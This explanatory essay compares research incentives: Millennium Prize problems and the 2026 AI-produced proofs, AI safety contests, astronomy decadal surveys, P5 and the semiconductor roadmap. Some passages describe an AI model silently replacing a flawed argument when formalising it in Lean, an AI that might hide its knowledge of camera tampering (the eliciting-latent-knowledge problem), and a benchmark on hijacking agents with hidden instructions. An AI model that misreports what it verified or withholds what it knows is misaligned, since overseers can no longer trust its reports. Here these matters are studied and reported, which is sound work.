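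The institute has completed this process once, for the Poincaré conjecture. Between November 2002 and July 2003, the mathematician Grigori Perelman posted three papers online. He used Ricci flow, Richard Hamilton's method for smoothing a curved space much as heat spreads through metal. The space can form singularities where it pinches off, and Perelman showed how to control them. He never sent the papers to a journal, so the institute had to use its discretion under the rules to decide what counted as publication. Other mathematicians spent several years writing out the argument in full, and the institute co-published one of these accounts.

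The institute announced the award in March 2010 and Perelman refused it, partly because he thought Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own. He had been following Hamilton's work since the 1990s, before the prize existed, so the money almost certainly did not motivate his work. The prize may still have helped by giving other people a reason to check the proof.

### The outside force in the Navier–Stokes problem

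The next claims came in 2026, from AI systems. The Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid of constant density are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (its resistance to flow) and f any outside force pushing on it. Fefferman's official text contains four statements, and a proof of any of them would settle the problem:

- In statements A and B, the solver proves that a fluid that starts smoothly stays smooth for ever. The force f is zero. A concerns unbounded space and B a pattern that repeats in every direction.
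- In statements C and D, the solver finds a smooth start and a smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts for ever, again in unbounded space or a repeating pattern.

Statements A and C could therefore both be true, because a fluid left alone might always stay smooth while one subjected to a carefully chosen force breaks down. One person could then prove A and another prove C, and both would satisfy the official terms while giving opposite answers to the question most people thought was being asked.

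Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw that the force might affect whether a fluid can break down. According to Scientific American, most experts leave it out when they write the problem because they assumed it made no difference. Someone looking for a breakdown can pick a motion that speeds up without limit, put it into the equations and call whatever is left over the force. The hard part is finding a motion for which that force stays smooth.

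OpenAI used this opening in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, which presents a proof of C and D. In the proof, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, and the large terms in the equations cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force. On 1 September, the company had heard rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems, and it set a system of AI agents to work on all the open ones. It later moved its resources to Navier–Stokes, where the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. The group had a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

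OpenAI does not intend to claim the million-dollar prize, so the money was not its motive. The list still influenced what it worked on, because the company chose its targets mainly by taking every Millennium problem still open.

Two months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no force pushing it. Alpöge is a mathematician at Anthropic, another AI company, and Buckmaster is at New York University. Their result would refute the idea that unforced fluids always stay smooth. It would also satisfy the official terms, which allow a force of zero. An explainer in the Hindustan Times reported that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released.

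Fefferman's text was precise enough for everyone to see that OpenAI's theorem fits it, but the theorem leaves open what many mathematicians wanted to know. A committee that wanted to refuse the prize for that reason would have to explain why its official statement should not be taken literally. Requiring f = 0 throughout would have been an easy fix in 2000, but only if someone had noticed that the force mattered.

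The institute also faced a dispute over credit. Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved on 15 August that the simpler equations for a frictionless fluid break down under a force. Buckmaster later accused Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, of urging him to take Alpöge's name off the work because of Alpöge's job at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

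The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the proof follows a strategy closely related to one by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Clay's rules allow the advisers to recognise earlier work that a solution depends on, or to include the people who did that work in the award, and here they would probably need to do one or the other. Prizes can also make people secretive. The Week's *Proof* reports the columnist Zeynep Tufekci's worry that mathematicians will stop presenting early results if a company can use them to finish first.

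In September the Clay Institute called the problem "apparently" settled and described its own process as "deliberately unhurried".

### A paper and a program that do not match

OpenAI released its proof both as a paper in English and as a program in Lean, a language for writing proofs as code so that a computer can check every step. Its model GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version. Readers could easily assume that the Lean version verified the paper.

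In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they differ. In one lemma, the paper controls m derivatives of a solution by using m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5 and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the two put different limits on the effect of pressure and reach them by different arguments.

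They illustrate this with a small example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked the model to write that argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). An AI system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it can repair a mistake or find a new route altogether. The code then shows that the theorem is true, but not whether the original argument was sound.

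Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains a mistake. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem has more support, but the English version, which mathematicians would learn from, still needs ordinary refereeing.

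Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no computer program can solve. Their claim is about all possible texts, so experts can still compare one paper with one program, as they did.

### Half of the Yang–Mills problem

On 26 October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem. That part requires showing that the theory is mathematically sound without simplifying approximations. The other part, the "mass gap", is still open. Mint reported that Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, guesses that a proof of the mass gap is "pretty far off". He thought the existence proof was an important milestone but unlikely to change how physicists work.

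OpenAI convened a committee of five outside physicists, who declared themselves satisfied on 10 November after checking that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponds to the existence problem. They published the code but not the model's 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand". Because OpenAI chose the physicists, their approval carries less weight than approval through Clay's process would, although outsiders can now examine the code.

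The official statement of the Yang–Mills prize problem requires proofs of both existence and the mass gap, so a complete proof of existence earns nothing by itself. Prizes are bad at rewarding such partial progress. Most of the groundwork dates from the 1980s, when Tadeusz Balaban developed the techniques that the new proof extends. Witten thinks that with ten people like Balaban the work would have been finished by the 1990s, which suggests that paying more people to work on the problem would have helped more than offering a prize for solving it.

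### Who checked the Riemann proof

Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, a few hours before the Navier–Stokes paper. He developed it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note and no readable proof. He built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 argument for a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge proposed a chain of mathematical transformations to replace it, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

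To show that such code settles Riemann's question, people have to check several separate things:

| Question | Who checked it, and how |
| --- | --- |
| Does every step follow? | Members of the Lean and Mathlib communities ran several independent proof-checking programs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and ran checkers of his own choosing. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks. |
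| Does the proof assume anything extra? | Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms. |
| Does the theorem match the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics? | Two independent tools compared them, and Sutherland also confirmed the match. |
| Does Mathlib's statement match Riemann's hypothesis? | The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that it does. Sutherland also tested whether the proof yields other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. |

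News outlets disagreed about the last of these questions. The Hindustan Times explainer reported that nobody outside the teams had confirmed that the code states the real problem. But Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement of 21 November in which the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certify "both the statement and the proof", so the explainer appears to be wrong about the Riemann hypothesis.

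The details of Sutherland's tests come from *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) on HeadTopics, a Japanese news aggregator, and the details of Rubinstein's come from Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is older than the proof, which is more reassuring than any single check. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll described that version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so the solver did not write the statement it had to prove.

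Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Understanding AI reported that mathematicians were still working through it. Masullo's proof takes longer to check, but people can read it. If it holds up, the Clay Institute will have to weigh it against the one Alpöge announced, which computers have checked but nobody can read.

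The institute has not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", International Business Times reported. As of December, no journal had published a readable account of the proof, so on an ordinary reading of the rules the two-year wait had not begun.

### Is a verified answer enough?

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) welcomed the announcement as a moment of "enormous historic significance". But it said mathematicians had yet to reach the "required state" of "rigorous human understanding", and expected getting there to be arduous. The institute wrote that its rules still rest on sound principles, which concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

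This reading of "general acceptance" is more demanding than it might have seemed in 2000. Mathematicians then rarely accepted a proof unless some of them understood it, so nobody needed to decide whether the prize was for a correct proof or for understanding. Lean can now verify a proof that nobody understands. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, is 98 or 99% certain that Alpöge's proof is correct, yet he told The New York Times that "we really wanted to know why it was true". Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, so for him the least interesting part was learning that it was true.

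Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Alpöge had admitted that his own summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense", and that the code was "full of garbage" even though it compiled. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended him and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." Calegari compared the search to looking through a library that holds every possible book, and said Alpöge had found the volume with the proof without claiming to have written it.

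Calegari has the stronger argument, as long as someone does the work of explaining the proof. A verified proof gives mathematicians something definite to study, and withholding it until Alpöge understood it would have helped nobody else. The proof is also immediately useful, because researchers have proved large parts of number theory by assuming a broader version of the hypothesis, which Alpöge's method also covers. Conrad's objection is more persuasive as a complaint about incentives. If the prize and the fame go to whoever gets the code to compile, the person who later spends three years explaining the proof may get very little.

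The institute hoped its problems would lead to new structures and methods, much as Hilbert valued Fermat's claim for what Kummer discovered while working on it. Terence Tao said in March, months before the proof, that mathematicians value such problems partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics. Stepanov's missing technique and its replacement look like a new idea, but people will need time to find out how many others the 17 million lines contain.

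### What studies of prizes have found

The Millennium problems are poor evidence about whether prizes work, since all seven were famous beforehand. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied a larger sample, the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. The society offered medals and money for better farm machinery, and at times it rotated the categories on a fixed schedule. The schedule stopped the society from choosing whichever technology was already doing well, so the results give some idea of the effect of the prizes themselves.

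They found that prizes attracted many more entrants and raised the quality of patents in the same period, especially under the fixed rotation. They also concluded that the increase didn't come only from inventors switching from other work. Medals had more effect than money. But judges in a farm-machinery competition could reward the best of that year's ploughs even if nobody had built an ideal one, which a mathematical prize doesn't allow.

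In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (2021), Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi studied prizes for past work. Using data on more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines, they matched topics associated with a prize to similar topics without one. In the five to ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers and gained 37% more new entrants than the matched topics. Growth was stronger when the prize was for recent research or came with money. The matching cannot rule out that prize committees are good at spotting topics that are about to take off, so some of the 40% is probably due to the committees' foresight.

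In *Prizes and Productivity* (2015), George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared Fields medallists with mathematicians of similar achievement who had not won the medal. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, after which the medallists published less and moved into unfamiliar subjects. This may still be good for mathematics, despite the fewer papers, if people with secure reputations try things that others can't risk.

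These studies suggest that prizes can draw people into a topic, and that much of this effect comes from recognition. None shows that a large reward leads someone to solve a particular hard problem they would otherwise have left alone.

### Contests in AI safety

AI safety researchers have also run contests, mostly for problems that nobody could state as exactly as a Millennium problem. In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas on "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might tamper with the camera, and the system might know this. The problem is how to train the system to report what it knows when the people who supply the training answers would be fooled by the picture.

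Contestants proposed training methods, and the judges looked for a case where each would fail. An entry could win a prize if the judges' existing counterexamples did not defeat it, so the contest rewarded progress as well as a solution. The center received 197 proposals. It gave 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize, and the judges later described counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

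The format is clever, but an entry's success depended on whether the judges could think of a counterexample. If they found none, either the method worked or they had missed one. A proposal in plain English can also mean several things, so the judges had to decide which version to attack. They had 197 proposals to review, whereas a Clay committee can take two years over a single solution.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which a group including Ian McKenzie and Ethan Perez announced in 2022, had a goal that was easier to measure. Language models usually do better at a task as they get larger, and contestants had to find tasks at which larger models do worse. Such tasks might be early signs of harmful behaviour that making models larger would not fix. The $250,000 fund offered a grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. The organisers also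 tested entries on models that contestants could not use, to guard against tricks that worked on only one set of models.

The organizers of the Inverse Scaling Prize awarded eleven third prizes but no first or second prizes, because no entry met the standard for them. In one winning task, a model had to finish a well-known saying with an unusual word, and larger models were more likely to recite the usual ending. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tried the eleven tasks on a model trained with about five times as much computation as those tested for the prize. Performance still worsened with size on only four tasks, and on six it had begun to improve again. The judges had measured correctly, but the trend changed with a larger model. The Clay Institute's prize for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't have this problem, because the truth of the hypothesis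 doesn't depend on computing power.

SafeBench, which the Center for AI Safety opened in 2024, paid for benchmarks. Its categories were close to the four problems in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, and the fund was again $250,000. In 2025 the judges gave three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. The top winners included Cybench, which tests whether AI agents can carry out computer-security tasks, and AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent working for someone else.

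SafeBench's judges chose the best entries, as the Royal Agricultural Society's judges did with ploughs, so they could award prizes without deciding whether anyone had solved a problem. Such a prize is easy to run and perhaps useful for attracting people. However, Cybench and AgentDojo had already appeared as research papers in 2024, and might well have been written without a contest. The judges also had no independent answer to compare a benchmark with, whereas a vehicle race has a finishing line, and organisers of protein-structure contests withhold the true structure until entrants have made their predictions. For a test of whether an AI system is safe, the true answer would be how the system behaves later, among people who are not testing it.

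## How decadal surveys rank projects in astronomy and physics

Governments pay for instruments such as space telescopes in advance, since no team could build one first and collect a prize afterwards. Governments can afford only a few, so astronomers have to agree on which ones to ask for. American astronomers do this through decadal surveys. The seventh, Astro2020, came out in November 2021 and covers 2023 to 2032.

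### How Astro2020 worked

Most federal money for American astronomy comes from three agencies: NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy. Every ten years they ask the National Academies, a private body that advises the government, for a survey. The agencies' instructions appear in the National Academies' *Statement of Task, Additional Guidance, and Panel Descriptions*, and the National Academies' *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2023) describes what the astronomers then did:

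1. The agencies write a charge. They told the Astro2020 committee to rank the most important activities for the decade, weighing scientific value against cost, timing and technical risk. They excluded instruments already under construction.
2. Astronomers send in white papers, short documents that argue for a question or an opportunity. Astro2020 received 573 on science, from more than 4,500 authors.
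3. Six science panels, each covering an area such as galaxies or cosmology, choose four questions for the decade and one area ripe for discovery.
4. Other panels consider which telescopes and programmes could answer those questions. They hear from the teams behind each proposal and receive independent estimates of cost and risk.
5. A steering committee of about 18 people combines the panels' suggestions into one programme.

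The survey took more than two years. Its science panels choose questions rather than telescopes, so a team has to show that its instrument would answer a question other astronomers also care about. This is only a partial safeguard, since anyone hoping to build a telescope can also write a white paper about the question it would answer.

Astronomers have generally avoided ranking all projects in one list, although people often describe the result that way. Earlier committees sorted projects into small, medium and large, and ranked them only within each size. The Astro2020 committee sorted them by function instead, which gave roughly the same groups. It named a top priority in most groups but did not rank one group above another, so a grant programme for individual researchers never competed directly with a flagship telescope. This protects small projects from always coming last, but it leaves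 the agencies to decide how much of the budget the large ones should get, which is probably the question that divides astronomers most.

The committee's first choice among large space projects was a telescope with a mirror about six metres wide that could look for signs of life on planets around other stars. NASA now calls it the Habitable Worlds Observatory. NASA had sponsored four detailed studies of possible flagships, and two of them, LUVOIR and HabEx, covered the same range of wavelengths. The committee saw disadvantages in both and drew up its own concept, according to *Decadal Survey Urges New Approach to Flagship Astrophysics Missions*. The committee estimated that the telescope would cost $11 billion and launch in the first half of the 2040s.

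For the most expensive projects, the committee also wrote decision rules, which state in advance what the agencies should do if a project runs into trouble or money runs short. NASA should not begin formulating the space telescope mission until it has finished a programme to develop the technology and a review has compared the plans with the budget. The committee wanted the NSF to secure a quarter of the observing time on each of two giant ground-based telescopes, or to aim for up to half the time on one if only that one proved viable.

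These rules are vague about how much money is too much. The committee that surveyed planetary science in 2022 was more specific about Mars Sample Return, the plan to bring rocks back from Mars. The committee said NASA should ask for extra money, instead of taking it from other missions, if the project's cost rose 20% or more above $5.3 billion or if the project took more than about 35% of the planetary science budget in any year. In 2023 an independent review put the cost at $8–11 billion, which was above the 20% threshold, but Congress had no duty to provide the extra money.

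The last safeguard is a review about halfway through the decade. In the 2010 survey, astronomers ranked LISA, a space mission to detect gravitational waves, third among large space projects, but NASA withdrew from an equal partnership with Europe the next year. In 2015 physicists detected gravitational waves for the first time, a discovery the survey's committee could not have counted on. Reviewers urged NASA in 2016 to restore its support, and NASA is now a significant partner in the European-led mission.

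### Webb and the independent cost check

Cost overruns on the James Webb Space Telescope led astronomers to distrust their cost estimates. In 2001 the survey committee ranked the telescope, under an earlier name, first among large projects and estimated its cost at $1 billion. By 2009 NASA expected to spend about $5 billion. An independent panel said in 2010 that the telescope would cost at least $6.5 billion, and blamed budgeting and management more than technical failures. The following year members of a House committee tried to cancel it. Webb launched on 25 December 2021 and cost NASA about $9.7 billion.

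The first figure is in year-2000 dollars and the last includes five years of operations, so the true growth was less than tenfold, though still very large. The 2001 committee relied heavily on what project teams and agencies told it, and a team competing for first place has good reason to be optimistic about cost.

In 2008 Congress asked for independent cost estimates in decadal surveys, and the 2010 astronomy survey was the first in its field to use them. The Aerospace Corporation, a contractor with no telescope of its own to propose, assessed the large projects. It did so again for Astro2020, where the assessment was called Technical, Risk, and Cost Evaluation. According to the National Academies, the evaluators, among other things, used the teams' own data on what could be cut from a design, added the price of launch vehicles, and tried both normal and optimistic budgets. They also scheduled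 the work so that the committee would not have to wait for it.

SpaceNews reported that independent assessments put Astro2020's flagship concepts at $10–20 billion each, with development times approaching two decades. The Planetary Society's *Your Guide to the 2020 Astrophysics Decadal Survey* gives a range of $5–17 billion for estimates that NASA commissioned, so independent estimators can apparently differ by billions.

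An outside cost estimate also applies only to the design that was assessed. In 2010 the assessors estimated that the telescope now called Roman would cost $1.6 billion. NASA later adopted a larger mirror that an American spy agency had given it and added an instrument for viewing planets. The 2016 reviewers asked for another independent assessment, and NASA then simplified the mission. It still cost $4.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Roman Space Telescope, NASA's next "great observatory," poised for Sunday launch* (2026). Much of the increase paid for a better telescope, but nobody had asked the 2010 committee whether it would still rank that telescope first at the higher price.

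The Astro2020 committee therefore proposed that NASA spend about $800 million over six years developing the Habitable Worlds design and technology before a decision at the end of the decade on whether to proceed.

### What became of the first choices

| Survey | First choice among large space projects | First choice among large ground projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1991 | Infrared telescope, launched in 2003 as Spitzer | Eight-metre infrared telescope, which became Gemini North and opened in 1999 |
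| 2001 | Webb, launched in 2021 | Telescope of about 30 metres, still unfinished |
| 2010 | Roman, launched in August 2026 | Rubin Observatory, which began its main survey in June 2026 |
| 2020 | Habitable Worlds Observatory, in early development | Shares in two giant telescopes. The NSF moved only one into final design in 2025 |

The three earlier choices for space launched after 12, 20 and 16 years. NASA (2026) had promised to launch Roman by May 2027 and launched it months early. In September the telescope sent back a first test image, and Live Science's *We are on our way to groundbreaking science* (2026) reported that NASA expected the first full science images in early 2027. On the ground, the Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026) announced the start of Rubin's ten-year survey of the southern sky. Its director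 said the team had worked on it for more than two decades.

This is a good, if slow, record of getting projects built, but it is weaker evidence of whether the surveys changed what astronomers built. NASA was already studying Webb when astronomers ranked it first in 2001, and might have built it anyway. The surveys' effect is easier to see in the designs. The 2010 committee put Roman together from several proposals for similar telescopes with different purposes, such as studying dark energy or counting planets. Without the survey, the proposals' supporters might have kept competing.

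### How particle physicists plan for less money

American particle physicists discuss and rank projects in separate stages. The discussion, called Snowmass after the Colorado resort that first hosted it in 1982, is a long series of meetings that the American Physical Society organises. Physicists propose and compare experiments there but deliberately don't rank them. A smaller group, the Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel (P5), then ranks the projects for the Department of Energy and the NSF. P5 reported in 2014, after the 2013 Snowmass, and again in December 2023.

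P5's charge gives it specific budgets to plan against. In 2014 the panel had two constrained scenarios, which differed by about half a billion dollars over the decade, and a third without a limit. In the lowest scenario, funding stayed flat for three years and then grew by 2% a year. The 2023 panel also had two constrained scenarios. One followed the amounts Congress had authorised in a 2022 science law, and the other grew by 2% a year. The 2023 report included a chart showing which projects the agencies should build, delay or drop at each budget level.

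P5's budget scenarios make physicists decide which projects would lose out before money runs short. Astro2020 was also asked for recommendations based on budget scenarios, but its committee concluded that it could not plan for so many contingencies and relied mainly on rules for the largest projects. P5 has an easier job because it advises on a smaller budget that comes mostly from one office. Its scenarios also help only when the actual budget is close to one of them.

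The Department of Energy's spending on particle physics rose from $766 million in 2015 to just over $1 billion in 2020. Physicists often credit the 2014 report with persuading Congress, because the field stopped arguing in public and asked for the same things. But the budget of the department's whole science office also grew by a little over a third in those years, about as fast as spending on particle physics. Unity may have helped the field keep its share of that budget, but it doesn't appear to have increased it.

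P5 was also willing to stop projects. In 2014 it told the Department of Energy to redirect work on a collider that would smash together muons, heavier relatives of the electron. In 2023 the next panel called for research on muon colliders again, as a possible route to a machine in the United States. The 2014 panel may have been right given what it knew, but people who leave a cancelled programme are hard to bring back nine years later.

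The 2023 P5 panel's first choice among new projects was CMB-S4, a set of telescopes to study the oldest light in the universe. The Astro2020 committee had also recommended it. In May 2025 the Department of Energy and the NSF said they could no longer support it, even though both particle physicists and astronomers had backed it. Later that year the department replaced six advisory panels, including the one P5 reported to, with a single committee.

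### When the White House disagrees

The president's budget office can ignore a decadal survey's advice. Three of President Trump's budgets proposed ending the Roman Space Telescope, and a fourth proposed a severe cut late in construction, according to Space Daily's *Trump targeted the Roman Space Telescope for cancellation or crippling cuts* (2026). Congress continued to fund it. In the text accompanying the 2018 spending law, legislators stressed the importance of the decadal process and refused to cancel priorities it had produced.

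For the 2026 budget year, the White House proposed cutting NASA's science programme by 47%. Congress cut it by 1%, to $7.25 billion, in a bill that passed the House 397 to 28 (Kiraly, *You just saved NASA's budget*, 2026). The White House proposed $3.3 million for the Habitable Worlds Observatory. Congress gave it $150 million and required the administration to spend the money (Jalopnik, *Congress Saves NASA From Trump's Proposed Budget Cuts*, 2026).

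Even so, Kiraly, who lobbies for NASA funding at the Planetary Society, writes that officials used the proposal to shrink research programmes, prepare to shut down 19 working missions and press more than 4,000 civil servants to leave. In April 2026 the White House proposed another cut, this time of 46%. Under that plan the Habitable Worlds Observatory would get $5 million a year through 2031. Stahl (2026), in *84 NASA missions at risk under new proposal*, describes this as functionally freezing the project. The committee had wanted the telescope's technology developed during those years.

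There is some direct evidence that the surveys contributed to Congress's resistance in the case of Roman. The 2026 bill is weaker evidence of their influence, because Congress rescued nearly everything, whatever its rank. The one large exception was Mars Sample Return, which the planetary survey had ranked first. Its cost had grown far beyond the estimate, and Congress did not rescue it. A high rank seems to help a project that is going well, but a project in serious trouble can lose its funding whatever its rank.

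### The case for surveys and against them

The best argument for decadal surveys is that they give legislators one set of priorities. A member of Congress cannot judge whether an X-ray telescope matters more than a radio telescope, and if astronomers lobby for both, the easy response is to fund neither. At a hearing on Astro2020, the House Science Committee first asked what the survey recommended and what might keep those recommendations from being carried out.

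Surveys also let astronomers reject projects without losing the cooperation of the people who proposed them. A team whose telescope comes third has at least been heard by its peers, and it can try again in ten years. A survey committee can even support closing an instrument that is already in use. The Astro2020 committee found that SOFIA, an infrared telescope that NASA flew in a converted airliner, cost too much for the science it produced, and supported NASA's plan to stop the flights, which ended in September 2022.

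Critics can also cite SOFIA, which astronomers recommended in 1991. It made its first observations in 2010, and by then other instruments had done part of its work. A commitment can easily outlast the reasons for it, because hundreds of people depend on a project once it is on the list. The next committee also usually assumes that the agencies will finish what the last one started, as the Astro2020 committee did for projects under way.

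The damage to small projects is more serious. In 2010 *Nature* ran an article about Webb headlined "The telescope that ate astronomy". In ground-based astronomy, the running costs of large NSF observatories have left less money for the grants that pay researchers to use them, and the Astro2020 committee expected this to become unsustainable by the middle of the decade. It made more grant money its highest priority for strengthening the field's foundations, and said the NSF should start new large facilities only once it had a plan for running them. Cost overruns do more harm than the rankings, because an agency with a half-built telescope will usually take money from whatever is easiest to cut.

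Critics also object that established researchers choose the projects. The clearest example of the risk is LIGO, the pair of detectors that first recorded gravitational waves. The Astro2020 committee called that discovery a watershed, but in 1991 the astronomer Anthony Tyson told a congressional subcommittee that colleagues he had polled opposed building LIGO by about four to one, largely because of its cost. Tyson did not oppose ambitious projects in general, and he later became chief scientist of the Rubin Observatory. LIGO went ahead because the NSF's physics division paid for it, so it did not need a place in the astronomers' ranking. Consensus is probably a poor way to choose risky ideas from a neighbouring field, and a country that used only surveys would miss some of the best ones.

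The National Academies' *The Space Science Decadal Surveys* (2015) reviewed 11 surveys in the earth and space sciences since 1964. It was largely favourable and drew lessons for later committees, including some on cost estimates that Astro2020 took up. It treated balance as one of the main difficulties, both between small missions that teams compete for and large strategic ones, and between the needs of today's researchers and those of the next generation. Because the National Academies run the surveys and call them a signature product, the review is more useful as a guide to running a survey well than as evidence that a field needs one.

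### What the method relies on

Ranking works in astronomy partly because three agencies pay for most of the work and ask for the list themselves, so a committee's choice can decide which projects get funded. If hundreds of organisations paid for their own research, as companies do in the chip industry, none of them would have to follow the ranking.

Astronomers also need costly instruments that they share. Researchers whose preferred telescope is not chosen can still apply for time on the one that is, which makes the result easier to accept. When research is cheap, there is less reason to choose, because ten groups can try ten approaches and a committee that picked one would hinder the others. Surveys therefore rank telescopes but leave individual grants to ordinary competition.

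Astronomy only loosely meets the third condition, that a field's questions last about ten years. The Astro2020 committee wrote that astronomers could not have framed many of its leading questions even a decade earlier. When astronomers ranked Webb first, nobody had yet detected the atmosphere of a planet around another star, and studying those atmospheres is now one of the telescope's main uses. A large telescope is general enough to stay useful when the questions change. The tests that AI safety researchers build are usually much narrower, so a committee that took two years to rank them might be ranking tests for systems that were no longer in use.

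## How the semiconductor roadmap kept an industry in step

From the early 1990s to the mid-2010s, many competing chipmakers used the same 15-year roadmap for planning, even though no committee could tell them what to build.

### Why one company could not move alone

To make smaller transistors, a chipmaker needs new lithography machines, which use light to print the circuit pattern onto silicon. It also needs masks that carry the pattern, light-sensitive chemicals called resists, instruments for measuring the smaller features, and software for designing and testing the chips. Different companies make most of these. A resist maker that is ready three years before the lithography machine has no buyers, and one that is three years late delays everyone else.

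Each supplier therefore has a reason to wait for the others. In *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, a study of the published roadmaps, Kyu notes a worry among their writers that sales alone could not pay for some critical technologies, such as lithography and inspection equipment.

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies dominated the market for memory chips (DRAM). In 1987 the US government and 14 American companies founded Sematech, a consortium to which each side contributed $100 million a year. The companies first tried doing research together, but Gargini (2023), in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues*, recalls that this stalled because none of them wanted to hand over its secret manufacturing recipes. By 1990 Sematech had turned to helping American equipment makers, whose machines all the companies would buy. Forecasters expected these equipment makers to die out within a few years,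 but by the mid-1990s they shared the market about equally with Japanese ones. Gargini worked at Intel and later chaired the roadmap, so he has an interest in telling a success story, but his account of the early failure is believable.

### From a national roadmap to an international one

Sematech's planners held the industry's first roadmap workshops in 1987 and 1988. A government advisory committee then proposed a one-gigabit memory chip by 2000, about a generation ahead of forecasts. Nearly 100 people met in April 1991 to judge whether this was feasible. According to Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, the industry generally thought the technology could move faster, but companies questioned whether speeding it up was worth the money.

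The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, took over the work. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, led its technology committee. In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met for three days in Irving, Texas. Eleven working groups, on subjects such as lithography, packaging and factory design, had already circulated a draft. The groups alternated between separate and joint sessions because the lithography group could not settle its targets without hearing from the people who would wire the transistors together. Participants openly debated any disagreements left at the end.

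The result covered five generations of chips, up to 2007. The association published a second edition in 1994 as the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS) and a third in 1997. In April 1998 it invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the project became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The working groups then wrote a full edition every odd-numbered year and corrected the tables in between.

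By 2005 the project had 1,288 contributors, according to ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition Executive Summary* (2005). Just over half worked for chipmakers and a fifth for suppliers of equipment and materials. Most of the rest came from universities, research institutes and consortia. This mix mattered because suppliers helped write the targets they had to meet.

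### How to read a roadmap table

Each working group mainly produced tables with one column per year. In every group's tables, the top row was the half-pitch of a memory chip, which is half the distance from one metal line to the next. In the 2005 edition, it fell from 80 nanometres in 2005 to 45 in 2010 and 14 in 2020. Below it, each group listed what its own technology would have to achieve by each year, such as how many defects a factory could tolerate or how many pins a package would need. A maker of inspection tools could look up 2010 and find the size of the features its customers would be making.

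The colour of a cell showed how ready the industry was:

| Colour | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| White | Factories already have a solution and are improving it |
| Yellow | Engineers know a solution but have not finished developing it |
| Red | Nobody knows a solution that a factory could use |

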